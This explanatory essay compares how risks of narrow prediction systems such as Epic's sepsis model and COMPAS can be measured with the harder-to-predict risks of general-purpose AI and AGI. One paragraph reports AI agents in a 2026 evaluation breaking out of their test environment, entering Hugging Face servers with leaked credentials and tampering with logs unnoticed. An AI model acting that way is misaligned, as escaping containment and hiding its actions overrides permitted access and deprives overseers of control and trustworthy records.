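# Predicting and Governing the Risks of Artificial General Intelligence Compared with Narrow AI Systems

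## Narrow systems, general systems and what can be predicted about each

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) systems do one defined task, such as estimating which hospital patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do many tasks that their developers never individually specified. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical, or at least disputed, level of AI that would match people across most cognitive work. Regulators have long experience with narrow systems, a few years' experience with general-purpose models, and none with a system that everyone accepts as AGI. How far their experience with narrow systems applies to the other two depends on what anyone can predict about each kind of system.

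### A sepsis alert and a chatbot

A sepsis alert is software that reads a patient's record, computes a score for the chance of sepsis and warns staff when the score passes a threshold. Its makers know what it is for and which people it will score before they switch it on. They also know that it can miss a patient who has sepsis or raise an alarm over one who does not, and a hospital can count both errors. The system is narrow because its job is fixed, regardless of how well it does that job. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, separates how many tasks a system can do from how well it does them. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was narrow and strong, while GPT-2, an early language model, was perhaps general and weak.

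A chatbot that also writes code and operates software is a general-purpose system. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, was an early example. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how OpenAI trained it to search the web and use other programs while working through a problem. They then imagine a more competent successor with the same design. Language models play mediocre chess at best, but if asked for a game, this system would download and run a chess engine and play better than any human. So the tasks such a system can do depend partly on which web pages, programs and accounts it can access, and nobody can list all those tasks in advance.

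### The ladder of generality

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in computing as a "ladder of generality". Each rung builds on the ones below it and reduces the effort needed to set a computer a new task. To predict sepsis with ordinary programming, someone has to write the rule, such as a certain temperature together with a certain heart rate for a set number of hours. With machine learning, the developer instead collects past records marked with who fell ill, and an algorithm derives the rule from them. With a large language model, a doctor could paste in a record and ask about sepsis, though nobody would have built a system for that use or measured the model's error rate on it.

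The ladder measures how much effort it takes to get a system to attempt a task, which can be far less than it takes to make the system reliable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic trials and those trials produced better data, but this took over two decades because safety limited how quickly the trials could expand. Narayanan and Kapoor call the gap between attempting a task and doing it dependably the "capability-reliability gap", and expect it wherever errors have serious consequences and simulation is difficult.

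AI's use in software has grown faster than they expected. In 2025 they judged that AI's effect on real-world software engineering appeared modest, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. Code may be a favourable case, though, because developers can often test it before anyone depends on it.

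### Why AGI has no agreed definition

There is no agreed point on the scale from narrow to general systems at which AGI begins. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularized the term from 2002, according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, and Goertzel wanted a name that would distinguish the work from research on narrow AI. His loose description included self-understanding and self-control. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and does not mention self-understanding. Gary Marcus notes in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that OpenAI used different wording in February 2023, when it wrote of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

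Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in every family of definitions of AGI. Some definitions, like the one in OpenAI's charter, depend on a system's effect on the world, such as whether it outperforms people at most jobs. That effect depends on laws, workplaces and what people allow the system to do, so no laboratory can test for it before release. Other definitions depend on a system's inner workings, such as whether it understands causes, but those workings are hard to observe. Most definitions use test scores, but a developer can train a system to do well on tests without making it useful at work. Todd adds that breadth and skill are both matters of degree, so any cut-off is arbitrary, even if the human level is a natural place to put one.

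*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that without a shared rule for settling claims, actors can propose thresholds that suit their own scientific, commercial or regulatory interests. Researchers also disagree widely when they are given a single definition, even about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled a small sample of 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. The Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 22.3% answered that such a system already exists and 3.9% that nobody can build one.

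Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses two definitions of human-level AI:

- **High-level machine intelligence:** AI that can, "unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- **Full automation of labor:** the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

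The group ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of the automation of every occupation by 2098. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is a set of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The group does not know why they are 56 years apart. Governments could cite this survey to support expecting AGI either in the early 2040s or at the end of the century.

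In policy exercises from 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. The report also warns that dangerous capabilities, such as those in cyberattack or biology, may arrive before AGI, however it is defined.

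### Capability, behaviour, harm and long-run effect

Forecasters who seem to disagree are sometimes predicting different things. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because a capability can exist long before it changes the economy. When predicting risk, it helps to separate four questions: what a system can do, how it will behave in a given setting, what harm will follow, and how society will change in the long run.

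A few numbers can summarize how well a sepsis alert works. The developer sets aside records that the model has not seen and counts how often its score is right, though even this test can mislead. Epic, an American maker of health-record software, trained its sepsis model on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model drew on a diagnosis that someone had already made. A chatbot is harder to test because there is no complete list of tasks from which to draw a fair sample, and success at one task is weak evidence of success at the next. In 2025 the programmer Alex Gaynor described how a language model built him a music player flawlessly but failed badly a few days later when he asked it to change some of his own code. Exam scores do not solve this problem. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor object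 that the exam gives too much weight to memorized knowledge, which language models are good at, and too little to the skills of legal practice.

A system's behaviour depends on its setting as well as its capabilities. Epic's model did far worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests, but a hospital could discover this by comparing alerts with diagnoses. The settings in which a chatbot is used are much harder to list. The developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", evidently did not foresee that people would hold long conversations with it, and it behaved erratically in those conversations.

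Models are harder to predict when they can operate software. In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation, AI agents (models that carry out long sequences of computer actions) got past the barriers around their test environment. They used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tampered with logs, as Amber Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* The researchers running the test did not know of the breach while it was happening, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr.

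Predicting harm requires knowing what people will do around the system. A missed alert may hurt nobody if a nurse notices the fever an hour later, and a correct alert does no good if the staff have learned to ignore the alarm. Still, everyone knows to look for late or needless treatment. With the chatbot, even the kind of injury isn't known in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, which is fraud by deceptive message. It may be impossible to tell from a request for a persuasive email whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, and the model can behave identically in both cases, because the harm lies in how an attacker combines the email with other steps that look equally innocent.

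Long-run effects depend on how institutions adapt. Over years, sepsis alerts might make nurses less practised at spotting sepsis unaided, or lead hospitals to staff their wards differently. Those effects are hard to foresee but mostly stay within medicine. A general-purpose technology affects many trades, and each adapts in its own way. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on Paul David's history of electrification. David found that electric dynamos barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganized the work.

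Sarma and colleagues cite the same history but doubt that the delay must recur, because software spreads over existing networks and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having used a product is a poor measure of adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are two years old, but the distinction between trying a tool and reorganizing work around it still holds. It is one reason a forecast of capability cannot also serve as a forecast of social change.

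As an exception to this order of difficulty, totals can be easier to predict than single cases. A motor insurer cannot predict which drivers will crash next year, but it can estimate fairly well how many will, because it has records of a great many similar drivers.

### Known odds and kinds of uncertainty

Motor insurance is a case of risk with known probabilities. Insurers estimate the probability of a new event from a set of past events, called a reference class. Probabilities can also come from an exact model of the situation. For example, a poker player who holds two hearts and sees two more among the three cards on the table knows that nine of the 47 unseen cards are hearts, so the chance that the next card completes a flush is 9/47, or about 19%.

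Without a reference class or an exact model, it matters whether anyone could find out more. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that further observation or research could remove. A driver who hears a rattle does not know whether the exhaust is loose, but a mechanic can look. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is the asteroid YR4, to which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The figure reflected the limits of their measurements, and later observations settled the question. (A danger of this sort, whose true probability may turn out to be zero, is what the two call a "speculative risk".)

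Stochastic uncertainty is uncertainty about how events will unfold, and further study is unlikely to remove it. A couple planning an outdoor wedding for next June cannot learn today whether it will rain. An analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% faces mostly the same kind of uncertainty. Many practical questions also involve uncertainty that study can remove. For example, testers can find out whether a chatbot will explain how to break into a computer when asked in a certain way, but not who will ask.

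Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or how to value the outcomes. Suppose three sisters inherit a house near an eroding cliff. One trusts the council's erosion map, another trusts a neighbour who has watched the cliff for forty years, and the youngest would rather lose the house to the sea than sell it to strangers. A better map might help the older two agree, but it would not settle their disagreement with the youngest, which is about how to value the outcomes.

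The probability of catastrophe from advanced AI is hard to estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times Australia reported. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people disagree about whether particular policies would raise or lower the danger. People also value the outcomes differently, since some include the loss of all future generations in the harm of extinction and others do not. A hospital can turn much of its uncertainty about a sepsis alert into known odds by counting errors for a few months, and counting also helps with the recurring uses of a chatbot. This can't yet be done for AGI, because there is no system that all sides would accept as an example of it.

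### Three positions on policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experience with earlier systems and technologies is a sound basis for AI policy, because AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt and people can remain in control of it. Others expect general AI to differ from what came before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes how automated research might compress years of progress into months, too fast for society to keep up. A third view is that the outcomes of AGI are too uncertain to plan for, because there is no reference class or exact model for calculating their probabilities.

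## What task-specific prediction systems have taught about risk

Hospitals, courts and welfare offices have used narrow prediction systems long enough for researchers to compare many predictions with what happened, and the results are often poor. Any attempt to apply experience with narrow AI to general AI has to start from these results and the methods that produced them.

### Counting errors on new cases

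To measure the risk of a narrow system, an evaluator first defines the population and the outcome. For a sepsis alert, the population might be every adult treated at one hospital in a given year, and the outcome whether each patient met a written definition of sepsis. The evaluator then validates the system on cases it has not seen, because a model can learn accidental patterns in its training records. External validation, on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, is a harder test because hospitals differ in whom they treat and how they keep records.

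Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it falls as the condition becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because, if 7% of patients develop sepsis, a device that never raises an alarm is correct for 93% of patients.

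A hospital can always catch more sepsis cases by lowering the score threshold that triggers the alarm, but this also causes more false alarms. Evaluators therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scoring would give 1.

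### Epic's sepsis model in use

Epic built its first sepsis model from the records of three health care organizations and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. Those hospitals had not supplied any of the training data.

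Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of them. It therefore caught 843, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, so 6,128 of the alerts were false. That is 17% of the 35,903 hospitalizations without sepsis, which makes the specificity 83%. For 1,000 admissions, with sepsis in 7% of them, the same rates give these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
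|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

About one in eight of the sepsis model's alerts was correct, and many of the correct ones added little. Only 183 of the 843 patients the model caught had not received timely antibiotics, or about five in every 1,000 admissions. The burden on staff also depends on how they use the alerts. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that if staff had re-examined patients at every high score to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have examined 109 patients for each case.

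MedCity News (2021) wrongly described the AUC of 0.63 as classifying patients correctly 63% of the time. An AUC measures how well the scores rank patients. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before turning the model on. Tuning the threshold could have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it could not have raised the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

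### Learning from the doctor's suspicions

The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came partly from how Epic defined the onset of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers set it at the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Antibiotic prescriptions were also among the model's inputs, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by prescribing them, and that score could then count as a successful prediction. Statisticians call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

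*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a sepsis model's apparent skill came from information that reflected what hospital staff already suspected. Across 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, the model's AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay. It was 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. With only the scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it was 0.47, which is no better than chance, and the model caught one case in five. Staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition in about 85% of sepsis cases, so an AUC for the whole stay mostly measures how well the model's scores match what staff already suspected.

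The antibiotics input is a likely but unproven cause of this failure. Any model also has less information to use early in a patient's stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The drop for Epic's model was larger, as one would expect if it had relied on doctors' decisions.

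Other weaknesses appeared only when the hospitals or their patients changed. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic even though the hospitals had fewer patients. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas.

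A weak predictor can still help patients if staff respond to it well. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomized trial of the warning system in its emergency department, where both doctors and pharmacists could see the alerts. Patients whose care team had the system received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than those who had usual care. AUC does not measure this kind of benefit because it leaves out what people do after an alert.

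### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in November 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported, citing company documents, that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. In a statement in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the new version still uses records of the medications a patient has received.

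*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., February 2026), the largest test so far, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model, which ran silently on the same patients. Excluding scores recorded after a clinician first showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the new model's AUC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The new model therefore passed much the same test that the old one had failed in 2024.

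False alarms remain common. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, and between 13% and 26% of the resulting alerts were correct. Per 1,000 visits, the system caught about 25 of 41 cases and raised 163 false alarms at Michigan, while at MetroHealth it caught 11 of 18 cases and raised about 40 false alarms. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

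The figures also exclude some of the patients who fell ill fastest. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

An alert can also make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. The study counted an infection as suspected when staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. Sepsis rates did not change after the new model came into use, which makes a large distortion less likely. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

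Hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with a total of 731 hospitals used the new model for real-time prediction, while more than 100 organizations still used the first version.

### Predicting what people will do

Many narrow systems try to predict a person's conduct or fortunes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, rather than a process in the body such as sepsis. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) coined the term "predictive optimization" for using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that individual based on the prediction. A college practises it when it admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not when it admits everyone above a fixed exam score.

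Narayanan and three colleagues read 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 applications that might fit the definition. They chose eight for close study, all of which were still in use and had serious consequences for the people they scored. These tools informed decisions about bail, child-maltreatment investigations, hiring, support for students, loans, checks on people at risk of suicide, places in health programmes and life insurance. The researchers raised seven objections and reported some evidence for each objection in all eight cases.

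An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly predict that a student will leave school, but if the student is leaving to move to another city, extra tutoring will not help. Decisions can also change the predicted outcome. Setting higher bail for a defendant with a high risk score may make the defendant more likely to reoffend.

Developers also have to predict something they can measure, which may differ from what matters. Optum, an American health company, used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need, and so underestimated the needs of people who were ill but had poor access to care. Courts want to predict future crime, but their records show arrests, which also depend on whom the police watch. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) draws on a survey of 153 clinicians to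 argue that the onset time in the Sepsis-3 definition differs from when clinicians would start treatment.

A third problem arises when the people a system scores differ from those in its training data. The Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. But in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of that in the training data, so its risk thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people.

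People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. American transplant officials once considered giving kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life. Younger patients would have had priority, so people with failing kidneys would have had less reason to protect their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed.

### Reoffending scores and the arithmetic of fairness

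COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It became the best-known example of unequal error rates in 2016, when Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica compared defendants' scores in a Florida county with their later arrests. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

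Both claims can be true. Suppose a score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of those it flags do reoffend. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 500 will reoffend, it flags 300 of those 500 and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, or 40%. In a second group of 1,000, of whom 200 will reoffend, it flags 120 of those 200 and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, or 10%. In general,

false-positive rate = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p),

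where *s* is the sensitivity, *v* is the positive predictive value and *p* is the share of the group that reoffends. If *s* and *v* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false-positive rates must differ too. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless the predictions become perfect. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and Wang and colleagues complain that developers who advertise a fair system rarely explain which kind they chose or why.

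COMPAS is also not very accurate. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. A simple formula with two inputs, the defendant's age and number of past convictions, also came close to matching COMPAS, which could use 137 inputs.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

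COMPAS might have done poorly because its data or methods were weak. The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether better data and many competing methods could predict people's lives more accurately. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

The data came from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth, with interviews and assessments up to the age of nine. Competitors received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, whether the main caregiver had lost a job and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. The organizers released the outcomes for half the families so that competitors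 could train their models, and kept back the rest to score the predictions.

The organizers received valid entries from 160 teams, which used a wide range of machine-learning methods. They scored each entry on a scale where 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant no improvement on guessing the average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. These entries were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four inputs, three describing the mother and one that was usually the same outcome measured when the child was nine. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Cleverer methods applied to the same data would probably not have done much better.

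A study with millions of families, or with different information about each, might predict life outcomes better, so this result does not prove that they are unpredictable in principle. But given the challenge's results, anyone who claims high accuracy from less detailed data, as sellers of these systems often do, needs to provide evidence. The challenge is less relevant to medical alerts, since Wang and colleagues distinguish social outcomes from more regular physical and biological ones.

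### Dutch childcare benefits

Since some predictions about individuals will be wrong, people need a way to challenge them. They have to know what data the system used and why it reached its result, and someone has to review their appeal. This requires money and staff time, which reduces the savings that developers promise. Wang and colleagues judged that none of their eight cases offered an adequate way to contest a decision.

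Wang and colleagues illustrate the possible consequences with a case from the Netherlands, where the tax authority began using a predictive algorithm in 2013 to look for fraud in childcare benefits. They report that the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents. Some parents faced debts of hundreds of thousands of euros, often because of incorrect data that they could not correct. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

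The algorithm caused only part of this harm. A Dutch parliamentary committee had reported a month earlier that officials applied an all-or-nothing rule, so a small paperwork mistake could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit. With a more accurate score, officials might have investigated different families, but the rule would still have ruined some of them. An analyst trying to predict the damage in 2013 would have needed to study the repayment law and the courts' attitude as well as the software.

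### Illegitimate by default

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate". They argue that a decision-making system must at least achieve the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise. They expect new systems to have the same seven flaws, because the flaws arise from steps that every such system involves, such as choosing what to predict and gathering past cases. They therefore argue that developers should have to show why a system is not harmful before anyone uses it, and they supply 27 questions for developers to answer. At present, critics usually have to prove harm afterwards.

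The presumption is weaker than a ban. A travel agency that predicts who is planning a holiday so that it can send them advertisements would have little to justify. A government that uses predictions to detain people would need a much stronger justification, because the consequences are severe and a defendant cannot choose another court.

The evidence that the argument applies to every such system is uneven. The researchers chose the eight cases from the 47 partly for their importance and available documentation, so the cases are not a random sample. For COMPAS, they had concrete evidence of six of the seven flaws. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, their evidence for each of the seven was partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to company secrecy and a lack of research.

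Defenders of prediction also point out that human judges are inconsistent and can be biased, and that fixed rules are crude. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that some policy problems need only a good forecast, as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real case of this kind, because the best decision always depended on what the intervention would do. They accept, however, that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. An obvious alternative to COMPAS is the two-input formula, which is about as accurate and which a defendant can check by hand.

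### Harms that outsiders could measure

The developers of these systems often failed to foresee the harm, even though they had chosen the task. Epic, for example, published performance figures that its system did not match at Michigan. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on this record to argue that advanced AI will spread slowly where errors can do serious harm, but it is also a reason to be cautious about relying on developers' own forecasts of risk.

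Outsiders could nevertheless measure much of the harm with ordinary methods. Wong and colleagues needed hospital records and a written definition of sepsis. The model did one fixed job thousands of times, so they could judge it on 2,552 cases of sepsis. Other researchers could repeat the test elsewhere, trace a likely cause and check whether the redesigned model was better.

These measurements came late. Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's first model when the 2021 study appeared, and the first large study of its successor across several health systems came out more than three years after the model's release. In the Netherlands, parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament worked for years to expose the scandal. Some errors are also hard to count. If a court detains a defendant because of a high score, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended, and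 a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan.

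## The case for building policy on experience with earlier systems

Most organizations that score defendants, borrowers or families for risk use statistical methods that are decades old, although researchers have since developed more powerful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this delay in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025 to argue that advanced AI will also spread slowly wherever its errors could do serious harm, and that institutions will therefore have time to learn how to govern it. They nonetheless compare AI's importance to that of electricity and accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

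### From old statistics to slow change

Their argument has four steps:

1. Organizations that use predictions to make serious decisions about people still rely mostly on decades-old statistical methods.
2. Caution and regulation explain much of this delay, because complex models are harder to test for every situation in which people will use them.
3. The same limits will apply to more advanced AI wherever errors are costly.
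4. Advanced AI will therefore take decades to transform such work, and institutions will have time to adapt.

The evidence for the first step comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier review of predictive optimization. Most of the systems it covered use regression, which multiplies each of a small set of chosen inputs by a weight and adds the results. Few use random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. They found none that used a transformer, the design behind large language models.

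Simple formulas are easier to check because a tester can see how, for example, a defendant's age changes a score. A tester cannot easily anticipate how a model with hundreds of inputs will behave in every court or hospital. Epic's developers used antibiotic orders as an input to their sepsis model, and Google apparently never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Regulators also cause delay, since the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses.

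Narayanan and Kapoor expect these limits to persist because much of what an advanced system would need to learn is not written down. Organizations hold a lot of this knowledge, so developers may have to refine a system separately in each industry, or even in each company. Privacy concerns can stop one hospital's lessons from reaching another. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies restrict how fast those experiments can expand.

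The second step is open to doubt, because organizations may keep old methods when new ones barely help. Simple formulas came close to matching both COMPAS and the best entries in the Fragile Families Challenge, so a court that keeps its regression model may have little to gain from a transformer. If this is the main reason for the delay, we can infer little from it about tasks at which advanced AI is much better than older methods. Hospitals are not always cautious buyers either, as the spread of Epic's first sepsis model showed.

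### Four stages between a discovery and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument also depends on separating four processes that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption grows, and it may require changes to organizations, customs and laws.

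In a program that drafts contracts, the language model is an invention and the program itself is an innovation. A law firm adopts the program when it decides to use it. Diffusion would include finding a new way to bill for work that no longer takes hours, training junior lawyers who no longer learn by drafting, and settling who is liable for a mistake.

Laboratory progress can speed up invention without speeding up the stages that follow. An AI system might propose a cancer drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials often require thousands of participants and take 10 to 15 years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design. They conclude that governments should worry less about how fast capabilities improve and concentrate on how people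 deploy them.

Narayanan qualified this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning. He said the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named self-improving AI systems as a possible cause. He does not expect self-improvement to make human work obsolete all at once, but the qualification matters for policy because experience with earlier technologies supports the forecast only as long as AI keeps affecting society in the same way.

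### Cars, factories and the stock market

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to show that competition can reward safety. They compare four developers:

- Waymo expanded conservatively, published information voluntarily and had the best safety results.
- Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results. It fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence, and it was due to shut down in 2025.
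- Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it.
- Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers as testers, faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety helped cause the commercial failures. Four companies are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible because a crash is public, investigators can usually connect it to a particular car, and officials can revoke a licence.

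Electric power took about 40 years to show its full benefits in factories, because owners had to reorganize the work around it. In a steam-powered factory, one massive engine drove the machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced steam with electric power and changed little else, which gained them little. Electricity could deliver power wherever a machine stood, so owners eventually rearranged their factories around the assembly line. This required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws. Narayanan compares those early attempts to the current hope that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for employees.

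Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within an hour. Automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply.

The Flash Crash supports the claim that regulators can act once a dangerous use of automation appears. It gives less support to the forecast of slow adoption, because automated trading was already common enough to help disturb the whole market before regulators introduced the new curbs. Regulators could also learn from the crash because the market recovered, but they could not count on a second chance after a failure that did permanent damage.

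### Normal does not mean predictable

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring surprises, and their guide corrects readers who took the word "normal" to mean otherwise. Nobody could have predicted the effects of cars and social media from the technology alone, because those effects depended on how people used it. Similarly, few observers foresaw how common AI companions would become, or "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that a flattering chatbot seems to encourage. Many people did predict that AI would soon be manipulating elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this has not happened. They describe AI's social effects three to five years ahead as "anyone's guess", even if its capabilities stop improving now.

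Earlier technologies can therefore suggest how quickly organizations will change, but not which harms will appear. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare to respond to surprises instead of trying to prevent every harm in advance. This takes time, because institutions have to notice an unforeseen harm, understand it and agree on a response. If adoption is fast, the forecast will be wrong and institutions may not have enough time to respond.

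### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that adoption is already fast. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. But much of its argument about adoption concerns systems people were using in 2025.

The group calls the evidence from risk scores "a relic of the 2010s AI debate". Sepsis alerts and reoffending scores dominated that debate because they were among the few uses of AI that seemed useful at the time. To install a sepsis alert, a hospital had to consult its staff, pay the developer, hire specialists to connect the software to its records, and train its doctors. A doctor can get a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan by typing in the plan.

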